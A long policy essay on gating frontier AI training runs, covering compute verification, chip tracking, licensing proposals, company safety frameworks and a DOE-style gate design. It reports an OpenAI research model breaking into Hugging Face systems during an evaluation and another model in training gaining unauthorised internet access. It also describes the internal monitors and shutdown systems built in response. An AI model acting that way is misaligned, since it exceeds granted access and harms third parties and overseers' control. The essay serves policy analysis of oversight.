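Replaying part of a run would give a regulator much stronger evidence. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in each interval. An inspector picks one interval, repeats the training from the weights saved at its start and checks whether the result matches the weights saved at its end. The developer can't easily predict which interval the inspector will choose, so faking the records would be risky. But the inspector needs a computer that both sides trust with the weights.

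*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests collecting evidence at the cable that connects a cluster to the outside world. Taps on the cable would capture the traffic for later verification, without modifying every chip. The design is still schematic, but it would suit a regulator that wanted evidence from a cluster it couldn't enter often.

Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A hidden site just below that size could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the old American threshold, in about ten months. A run of 10^27 FLOP in seven months would take nearly 140,000 chips and about 140 megawatts, which would be much harder to conceal. So a government could probably enforce a gate on the largest runs with current methods, but a developer determined to hide could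 probably evade a gate set at the old threshold.

Someone might already have enough chips to attempt a frontier training run without approval. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. Most of the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners nobody has identified. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

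### Export controls and runs that move abroad

The US government already has legal power over exports and has used it since October 2022 to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. This lets it influence who can train a frontier model abroad, but chip export restrictions can't stop an American company from training one in the United States.

Controls on a finished model are more doubtful. LawAI, a legal research organisation, says the Commerce Department used improvised and possibly questionable authority when it put export controls on Anthropic's Fable in 2026, and gave the company no due process. LawAI takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but blames the lack of a law designed for such cases.

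Export rules matter to a training gate because a developer that fails the gate might continue the run in another country. The weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up four terabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit connection could send abroad in less than an hour. Moving a cluster takes months, but a developer that had already rented a suitable one abroad could resume the run the same day, although it would probably also need to send some other training data.

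The licence should therefore cover the company wherever it trains. Belfield's proposal includes companies with headquarters in the regulating country, and Aguirre's would also include those that do business in the United States or use chips made there. A developer that tried to leave altogether would have to give up American customers and find another source of chips.

Another source of advanced chips would be hard to find for now. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, ASML, makes all the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and that TSMC makes almost all of the chips. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would rely on this concentration. Countries could import the newest chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Ansari warns that other manufacturers may catch up in about the time it takes to develop secure chip controls.

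Smugglers already get round the existing restrictions. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it indisputable that AI chips are reaching China and other unauthorised countries. It assesses a system for locating chips in which servers at known locations send messages to a chip and time its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. CSET thinks this system, combined with inspections, would produce useful leads at a significant but feasible cost, but that policymakers have given too little attention to its shortcomings.

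A trade group that includes Nvidia called chip tracking "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia staff privately told Representative Bill Foster that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill that would require tracking, which negotiators are considering for the annual defence act, describes the inspections only as "periodic". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that they should be unannounced, because owners could otherwise move chips before the inspectors arrive.

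A foreign rival that makes its own rules is a harder problem than a company that moves abroad. Aguirre suggests that the United States pause its largest runs while it negotiates, and warn other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't pause theirs. This limits how far the United States could fall behind, but a run might then pass the gate for reasons unrelated to the model's safety.

Some gates put a country at little disadvantage to a rival that is free to train without them. An early security review, for example, takes little time and makes it harder for the rival to steal the model. Most of the disadvantage comes from pausing runs or refusing to approve them, so a country acting alone should probably do so only when a model has shown a specific danger.

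### Conditions on contracts, land, power and loans

A government can also attach conditions to something a developer wants. DOE hosts company-owned AI machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne and could write training gates into such agreements. The director of DOE's energy lending office sits on the board that advises on the department's largest projects, so its members could in principle also review the conditions on a loan. A purchasing agency could refuse to buy any model whose developer skipped an independent evaluation.

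These conditions need less new law than a general licence, because the company accepts them in a contract. They can also be precise. For example, a loan agreement could release money in instalments and let the lender withhold the rest after a failed test. This would restore DOE's original method, control of the budget, for at least part of the cost.

But a company can decline the deal, and a developer as rich as Anthropic doesn't need a government loan to pay for a run. Courts also limit the government's use of a benefit to control what the recipient says outside the programme it funds.

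Electricity might be the strongest of these levers, because even a rich company can't buy a large grid connection quickly. But the officials who approve connections mostly consider reliability and price, and would probably need new authority to refuse one over AI safety. They would also have to refuse before the connection was live. Cutting off the power later would stop the cluster's other work along with the training run, and an official might hesitate to do that if the cluster served hospitals or banks.

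### Investors, boards and liability

Investors could in theory play DOE's role by putting the money for a run into a separate account and releasing part of it each time an outside evaluator confirmed that the model had passed its tests. A company's board could also require a vote before releasing each share of the compute. Contract and company law already allow both.

Investors have little reason to demand gates that protect the public, because they gain if the model succeeds and lose at most what they invested if it harms other people. The government could become an investor too, as the Pentagon has by buying stakes in private companies. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that a Senate panel wants rules and an oversight board for those purchases. But a minority stake doesn't normally let a shareholder veto one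 project, and it would give the government a financial interest in approving training runs.

Aguirre would use liability to change companies' incentives. Companies would be liable for any harm done by a highly capable, general and autonomous system, even if they had not been careless, and each company involved could be made to pay for all of the harm. Executives and directors could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by getting an agency or an accredited auditor to approve its safety case.

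A board facing those risks would have good reason to stop an alarming run, and so would the company renting out the chips. But the threat of liability works only on people who expect to be caught and are able to pay. A small developer could go bankrupt long before it compensated the victims of a major accident, and no payment would undo a pandemic. Aguirre thinks liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm and proposes it mainly because it could start sooner than full regulation.

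### Paying for the run with public money

The government can control the budget if it pays for training. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot project, increase its investment gradually based on the results, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. At each increase, governments could demand evidence and withhold the next instalment, as DOE does.

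The partnership would probably need a lot of private capital. At its latest quarterly rate, Anthropic alone would spend about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, while DOE's entire annual budget is around $50 billion. Any law creating the partnership would therefore have to keep the gates in force regardless of who paid.

DOE's long struggle to stop the MOX plant should also make people cautious about giving the builder and the regulator the same boss. A national AI project would have contractors and supporters in Congress too, and its officials could argue that stopping would let a rival country win. The project would also have no power over private projects until it absorbed them.

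The government can oversee AI models it doesn't fund. In 2025, two senators proposed mandatory evaluations before release under a programme inside DOE, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would give DOE control of a gate, and its supercomputing experience would still be useful.

### The case for and against licensing

The best argument for licensing is that it applies before harm occurs. Governments usually act afterwards, and Mark and Scher give examples, such as the United States creating the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. An aviation regulator can learn from a crash and make the next flight safer, but a stolen model that helps people build biological weapons may be impossible to take back.

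Licensing once had industry support. OpenAI advocated it in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but more recent American policy has moved towards requiring developers to publish their safety plans. Publication is cheaper than licensing and harder for officials to abuse, but it leaves the decision to continue with the developer.

Smith raises a common objection when he warns that complicated rules could lock in a handful of powerful companies. Suppose a full review costs $10 million. That is 1.4 percent of a large developer's $700 million run but 7 percent of a smaller developer's $140 million run. A newcomer also has no earlier frontier model on which to test its safeguards, and no forecasting record that could earn it a shorter review. The regulator could reduce these disadvantages by charging fees in proportion to compute and paying for evaluations of first-time applicants,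 but it couldn't remove them entirely without weakening the tests.

Officials could also abuse the power to refuse approval. When DOE rejects one of its own projects, the loss falls on another part of the same department, but a government that could halt a private training run could punish a company for its politics or favour a better-connected competitor. The dispute over Fable suggests that this danger already exists without a licensing law, because officials can use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. A statute that required published standards and written reasons would give them less room to do so. The courts would have to hear appeals within days or weeks, since a developer that won its case a year later would find its plan obsolete.

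Slow procedure could also make the system fail. Mark and Scher think ordinary US agency rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes independent verification, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that freezing perfect rules in place won't work. He prefers competing private verifiers who are accountable for the results. Congress could put the gates and the forbidden harms in the statute and let the regulator approve new tests without a full rulemaking. Private verifiers could then do much of the testing, provided the regulator chose them.

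Compute is also a poor proxy for some dangers, and better administration won't fix that. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a small drug-discovery system that researchers repurposed to look for poisons. In under six hours, it produced tens of thousands of candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. No plausible threshold for frontier training would have covered it. A licensing system for large runs would therefore need separate rules for specialised biological and chemical models. The revoked American order attempted this with a lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

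The objections to licensing are strongest when a licence gives officials wide discretion over many developers, and much weaker when it covers only a few runs a year, each costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and can be refused only on published grounds. The narrower law would miss some dangerous models, but it would at least give a government the power to stop the largest runs, which today it would have to improvise or ask for.

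## Gates that AI companies and governments already use

Without a licensing law, American officials improvised in 2026 by applying export controls to two Anthropic models, and they asked OpenAI to limit a model launch. Both companies also delayed some of their own training. These arrangements control different steps: the start of training, the company's own use of a model, and the model's public release.

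### Company safety frameworks

Several leading developers have published policies that tie a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these policies share, including conditions for halting deployment or development, and timetables for testing. A halt applies when a dangerous ability appears before the developer has suitable protection against it.

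The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds that serve as gates. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the High threshold before deploying it. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

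For DOE's largest projects, a committee similarly advises and a senior official decides. But the official also needs money from Congress, while OpenAI's leadership can go ahead without anyone else's agreement.

OpenAI first used the Critical threshold in 2026. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached Critical for cyberattacks, and it confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

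OpenAI could classify Astra only after training enough of it to test. A developer can therefore use a capability threshold to stop a run partway through, but not to decide whether to start the first run that crosses it. A gate at the start has to be based on forecasts and security.

### OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI research model broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then decided job by job what could restart.

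OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Before starting that run, OpenAI wanted to do smaller training runs, test its safeguards and gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

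This comes close to staged authorisation of training. Permission for the large run depended on evidence from smaller ones, much as DOE wants a working prototype before it fixes a baseline. But OpenAI didn't say what results would be good enough, so outsiders can't tell how hard the gate was to pass.

OpenAI also required automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its earlier Sol. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

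On 20 September, another model in training gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the target by a wide margin.

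OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the reason: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company said it would continue the pause until it had confirmed the repair and had people attack the system again to look for weaknesses. The pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI added two independent layers of protection.

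OpenAI wrote down an assumption, found that it was false and stopped related work until it had dealt with the problem. In one respect this worked better than DOE's rule on deviations, which lets work continue while officials decide what to do about a broken baseline. At the $5.5 million a day estimated earlier for an idle $10 billion cluster, an 11-day stop would cost about $60 million, or less if some of the chips could be used for other work. The weakness is that OpenAI both set the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them.

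OpenAI has since made stopping faster with a central system called the Control Room, which can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if researchers haven't put a stop function in their own programs, and if the Control Room fails, frontier models in research stop too. OpenAI could easily use this system to carry out a regulator's order to halt a run, but someone at the company would have to be willing to obey it.

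### Reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Each move to the next stage follows a safety review of the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group can examine the decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold the model if the evidence is insufficient.

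During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm. Its frontier training runs are not connected to the internet.

Internal deployment removes much of that isolation. Staff can use the model for ordinary work, and it may have access to the internet, company messages, source code and OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests whether the model tries to bypass security restrictions, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how it behaves in realistic tasks. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes the alignment evaluation as mandatory before broader internal deployment of Astra.

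Before release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and publishes a summary of the results. Outside organisations test its most capable models. Reviewers also re-examine the monitoring alerts from when staff were using the model, so one stage provides evidence for the next. DOE's nuclear safety analysis also builds on earlier stages, but OpenAI has the advantage of observing the model itself in use before the final gate.

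These reviews can lead to refusals. OpenAI dropped a planned model release in September, according to the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. One cancelled release doesn't show how often reviewers accept a weak safety argument, but some other gates have no refusals on record after years of use.

Review before training is less developed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case as a goal, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. That seems a fair description of the problem, but it leaves OpenAI to decide how incomplete a safety case can be before a run should wait.

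OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside organisations that study AI models, have worked inside the company since November. They evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their access should make it harder for OpenAI to pass a model on poor evidence without anyone noticing, but evaluating a model doesn't in itself give them the power to reject it.

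### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic has applied a gate at the earliest step, before pretraining. On 30 November, its chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it could then meet, and it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights.

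No incident caused the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei would extend it if necessary. This gate deals with security early, as CD-1 does, but it has no outside reviewer, and Amodei announced the delay without giving a test for when security and alignment are good enough.

It is also hard to know what Anthropic would have done otherwise. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a false claim this public. A regulator could answer the first reader's question by comparing the training schedule from before the decision with the cluster's records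 afterwards.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

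Two to three days of slower progress is only about 5 to 7 percent of a six-week delay. Anthropic delayed one pretraining run but continued its research, and better methods developed during the wait can make the later run more effective. A gate on the largest run would also slow progress only a little if a developer could continue thousands of smaller experiments. But Anthropic said it wanted the time mainly to improve security and alignment. If six weeks of work prevented a theft of the weights, the delay would be worth far more than three days of progress.

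Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait between training each model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research meant to make future models more capable. This gate applies to one kind of internal deployment, and it opens after 14 days regardless of what anyone has learned about the model. Anthropic could strengthen the gate by requiring the model to pass certain tests during the wait.

The wait may still have more effect than the delay to pretraining, because it applies again with each new model. Lifland's group estimated what would happen if a developer kept using it while AI increasingly automated AI research:

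| Policy | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain, and the second row assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's rule is narrower, so a company following it could release a series of modest updates, none of which clearly advances the frontier, and use each immediately. This is the same difficulty as deciding where one training run ends and another begins, and here the company decides for its own models.

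Amodei suggests that Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen it. He also wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training or internally deploying a new frontier model. The government could block either step if the risk to the public were unacceptable, which would create a real gate at the start of training. Anthropic's voluntary steps also include pausing launches, so the company already holds back models at both ends of the process.

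### The government's gate at release

The Trump administration began 2026 firmly opposed to licensing. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The administration's executive order of 2 June then started work on a voluntary framework for frontier models, under a section that may not be used to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

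Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both models. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after showing officials its plans and the model's capabilities. The company had intended to release the model generally, and said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. It also gave the government the partners' names. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

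*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, argues that these actions amount to licensing without authority from Congress. The centre says OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. It also objects that the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but refused to publish it. Officials could therefore favour one company, or let one political party use a new model before another, without the public finding out.

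Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported in September, however, that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. By that account, OpenAI shared information and accepted a temporary request, and the June order still rules out a permit system. The export controls addressed a particular danger, and even the Center for American Progress accepts that this danger may have justified the action.

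Licensing is the more convincing description of what happened with GPT-5.6. OpenAI had a finished product that it wanted to sell, but it changed the launch when officials asked and waited 12 days for their approval. The law didn't require a licence, but OpenAI had good reason to fear the consequences of launching without approval. The charge of licensing fits training much less well, because neither the controls on Anthropic nor the request to OpenAI stopped a training run.

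The 12-day review was fairly short, close to the 10 days that would be reasonable for a gate where expensive hardware sits idle. But OpenAI had no published standard to prepare for and no guaranteed decision date. DOE's Order, despite its loopholes, lists the required documents and names the official who can approve them, while an AI developer dealing with the US government in June 2026 had neither a list nor a named official.

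The Center for American Progress would keep the government's power to restrict a model, but as a temporary power with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overturn a decision. Amodei similarly wants a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports giving the government power to block models but doubts that any process could avoid disputed judgements, because risk assessment is still too weak. Published rules would at least show which judgement an official had made and let a court examine it.

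### The White House accord

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

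The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, after a meeting between the companies and the government's AI task force, the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
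- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These are useful preparations for a gate, but none of them requires a company to delay a model. The auditors have no deadline, so a company could hire one in December, release a model in January and receive the audit in March. Each company also hires its own auditor, whereas DOE's central office chooses the outside experts who review a project.

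Nvidia, which supplies much of the hardware for frontier training, signed the accord. The published deadlines don't include a promise by Nvidia to sell chips only to developers that passed an audit. Such a promise would have given the accord some of the power that a funder has when it controls a project's budget.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

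Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could still block a model, but developers would have less guidance on how to avoid that. This resembles a DOE gate with an approving official but no list of required evidence. The act would give the power used in June a stronger legal basis but leave much of the uncertainty that companies faced then.

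Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the clearest gate of the three, would require officials to approve an advanced model before its developer releases it. An understaffed regulator would therefore delay releases, whereas a regulator with only the power to block them would let models through unexamined if it didn't object in time. But the approval requirement applies at release, when the developer may already have used the model internally for months.

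The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes further towards controlling development. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

This last power is the closest that any of the three proposals comes to staged authorisation of training. A regulator could set a limit, examine the models developers produced under it and then decide whether to raise the limit. The limit could be a maximum score on certain tests or a maximum for an input to development, such as compute.

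Both versions have problems. Test scores are closer to what the government cares about, but a developer doesn't know a model's final score when a run starts, and a test becomes useless for measuring growth once models get nearly everything right. Compute is easier to measure, but algorithms improve as well. Suppose the regulator let the compute in the largest runs double once a year, instead of growing fivefold. Over 18 months, compute would grow by:

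2^1.5 ≈ 2.8 times

If better algorithms continued to halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, they would add the equivalent of:

2^(18 ÷ 8) ≈ 4.8 times

Together these give about 13 times as much effective compute, compared with about 53 times without the limit. The limit would slow growth considerably, but a regulator that looked only at the 2.8 figure would badly underestimate how capable the new models might be. The regulator would have to test the models and adjust the limit as methods improved.

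A general growth limit also differs from a gate for an individual project because it would hold a developer with excellent safeguards to the same ceiling as a careless one, unless the developer got permission to exceed it. DOE lets a project proceed when that project's own evidence is good enough. The SAFE AI Act's power would be closest to a DOE gate if officials used the ceiling as a default and raised it for developers who justified a larger run.

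Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research, including their experiments, than block models that reach a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. He argues that blocking models in this way, which depends on safety cases, is currently the wrong way to control the pace of AI. His concern about disputed risk judgements counts against staged authorisation in general, since somebody must judge the evidence at every gate. A research limit would need fewer such judgements and would also cover the small experiments that continued during Anthropic's delay.

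However, a research limit would restrict work on safer training methods as well as more powerful ones, unless officials could separate the two, which would require the same disputed judgements. I would use a growth limit to give reviewers time, alongside gates on the largest runs so that reviewers could act on what they found.

Another problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start around July 2028. By then, frontier training compute would have grown about 11-fold if it kept growing fivefold a year, and a developer could have completed two seven-month runs back to back. A new agency needs time to hire people and write rules, but Congress could immediately require companies to report planned runs and let the regulator halt a run in an emergency while it prepared the other measures.

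Some people object to the whole direction of these proposals, from opposite sides. Lifland thinks even a strong domestic slowdown would be too short, because making superintelligent AI safe may take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause AI research and negotiate an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable. Lehane supports binding federal rules but wants them to apply only to the few well-funded laboratories developing the most capable systems. That restriction would suit a gate on the largest training runs.

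Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and adds that liability alone isn't enough because companies' incentives don't line up with the public's. If passing a review removed liability, developers would have a reason to do the minimum needed to pass, and a small regulator would be under more pressure to find every problem itself.

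### State and European duties

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and places the heaviest duties on developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year. According to TensorFeed, a developer's main duties are to publish its approach to catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and publish a risk summary before deploying a new model. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the risks of using their models internally. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

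SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before release, but it doesn't require state approval. A developer that honestly reports that its model is alarming may still be able to deploy it. The law is still useful because it makes it easier for others to object and gives a future regulator documents to start from.

OpenAI supports the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. It also endorsed AB 1405, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2026 to set registration and independence rules for AI auditors. Such rules could make the White House accord more meaningful, because a company can meet the accord's deadline by hiring an auditor that is too close to it.

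The European Union's AI Act applies earlier in development. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the notice can arrive before training finishes and perhaps before it starts. The developer doesn't need permission to train, but the Commission can later restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

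OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties in Europe and California. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it uses the legal compute thresholds, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI can therefore examine a model for one reason under the law and for another under its own policy. A common definition would avoid some duplicated work, but a regulator should keep both triggers, because each applies to some models that the other does not.

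### Where gates are strong and where they are weak

The table compares the main arrangements by the step they control and what happens after a refusal.

| Arrangement | Step | Who decides | Evidence | Does refusal bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | Start of pretraining | Anthropic | Security and alignment | Only while Anthropic chooses |
| OpenAI's August hold | Start of a large reinforcement learning run | OpenAI | Smaller runs and tests of safeguards | Only while OpenAI chooses |
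| OpenAI's safety reviews | Internal deployment and release | OpenAI | Tests of the model and its safeguards | As company policy |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use in capabilities research | Anthropic | None beyond the passage of time | As a voluntary experiment |
| June export controls | Release and access | Commerce Department | No published standard | Yes, by law |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Release | OpenAI, at the government's request | Plans and capabilities shown to officials | Not formally |
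| White House accord | No specific step | The companies | Audits and board reviews | No |
| SB 53 | Before release | The developer | Published risk summary | No approval needed |
| EU AI Act | Notice during planning or training; powers over the market | The developer, then the Commission | Risk assessments and tests | Yes, once the Commission acts |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Proposed federal regulator | Evaluations | Yes, if enacted |
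| SAFE AI Act | Growth in capabilities | Proposed federal regulator | Evaluations, with evaluators inside companies | Yes, if enacted |

Release has the most gates and the only ones that an American authority has enforced. This is partly justified, because evaluators can test a finished model and a refusal at that point affects a product that people outside the company are about to use. Release is also the step that officials can see without inspecting a data centre.

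OpenAI has a fairly serious gate for internal deployment, but outsiders have little power over it. The start of training has the least protection. Two companies have delayed their own runs, and the European Commission may receive a notice, but nobody in the American government routinely decides whether a frontier run should begin.

The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence that this distribution is wrong. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so even a perfect release gate would not have applied to it. The September incident also happened during training. In both cases, the useful controls were those around the model during development.

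OpenAI and Anthropic now agree with much of the argument for an earlier gate. OpenAI wants to require developers to document safety before they continue frontier reinforcement learning, and Amodei would let the government block training. Lehane acknowledges that the laboratories "largely set their own rules". The laboratories have already shown that they can stop a run for days or delay one for weeks. Congress would need to decide who outside a company can require it to stop or delay a run.

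## A training run taken through adapted gates

This illustrative design uses a fictional developer, regulator and training run. It assumes that Congress has passed a licensing law and required data centres to refuse unlicensed runs, because a developer could otherwise ignore every gate.

The developer wants to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, twice the estimated compute of Grok 4, in 90 days. This would take about 325,000 H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation. A frontier run in late 2026 probably takes seven months, more than twice as long. A short run makes the gates look worse, because any fixed delay is a larger share of it.

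### Five gates for one run

| DOE gate | Counterpart for a training run | Evidence required | Who decides | What approval releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-0, mission need | Notice of a planned run | Purpose, rough compute, the developer's earlier models | A case officer | Permission to plan, and a booked review team |
| CD-1, alternative and cost range | Choice of approach | Range of likely capabilities, comparison with a smaller run, security plan, plan in case of refusal | The approving official | Permission to reserve hardware |
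| CD-2, performance baseline | Run baseline | Tests of smaller models, loss forecast, capability limits, working monitoring and shutdown | The approving official, after an outside review | A fixed compute budget |
| CD-3, start of construction | Start of training | Confirmation that the cluster matches the plan and nothing important has changed | The approving official | Permission to start training, with the first tranche of compute |
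| CD-4, start of operations | Use, then release | Complete safety case, tests of the finished model | The approving official, if the safety evaluator agrees | Permission to use the model internally, and later to release it |

The notice is useful mainly because it lets the regulator book reviewers months ahead. The Department of Energy expects its risk committee to fit its assessments around a project's schedule, so that a project without problems doesn't wait for the committee.

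One official makes all the later decisions, as on a DOE project, which can have only one Project Management Executive at a time. The safety evaluator doesn't report to the approving official or the developer, and has to agree before anyone uses the model.

The security evidence needs a standard that developers know well in advance. Belfield cites five security levels defined by RAND and says that in 2024 no company met level 3, which should probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. A regulator that had required level 3 then would have refused every frontier run. That might have been right, but a developer can't fix weak security in the few weeks before training starts.

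At the baseline gate, the regulator could copy part of OpenAI's September guidelines for safety cases. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a second staff member must write a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. DOE's risk committee only records dissenting votes, so OpenAI's written rule is stricter. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so the regulator would still make its own decision after reading the dissent report.

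The final gate has two steps because staff will want the model before the public gets it. DOE has a precedent in CD-4A, which can let people occupy a building before operations start. For the model, the first approval would cover a small group of staff, and the developer would need further approval for wider internal use and for release.

### A check at each fourfold rise in compute

CD-3 releases only part of the compute, so the regulator has to decide when to examine the model again. Models tend to improve by roughly similar amounts each time their compute grows by the same factor. One natural schedule is therefore a check each time the compute has risen fourfold. If the cluster works at a constant rate, the day of each check is simply 90 multiplied by the share of the run completed:

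| Share of the run | Compute used (FLOP) | Day | Training days until the next check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/64 | 1.6×10^25 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 1/16 | 6.3×10^25 | 5.6 | 16.9 |
| 1/4 | 2.5×10^26 | 22.5 | 67.5 |
| Whole run | 10^27 | 90 | |

If training stops for 14 days at each of the three reviews, the reviews add 42 days and lengthen the run from 90 days to 132, an increase of 47 percent. They would lengthen a seven-month run by about 20 percent.

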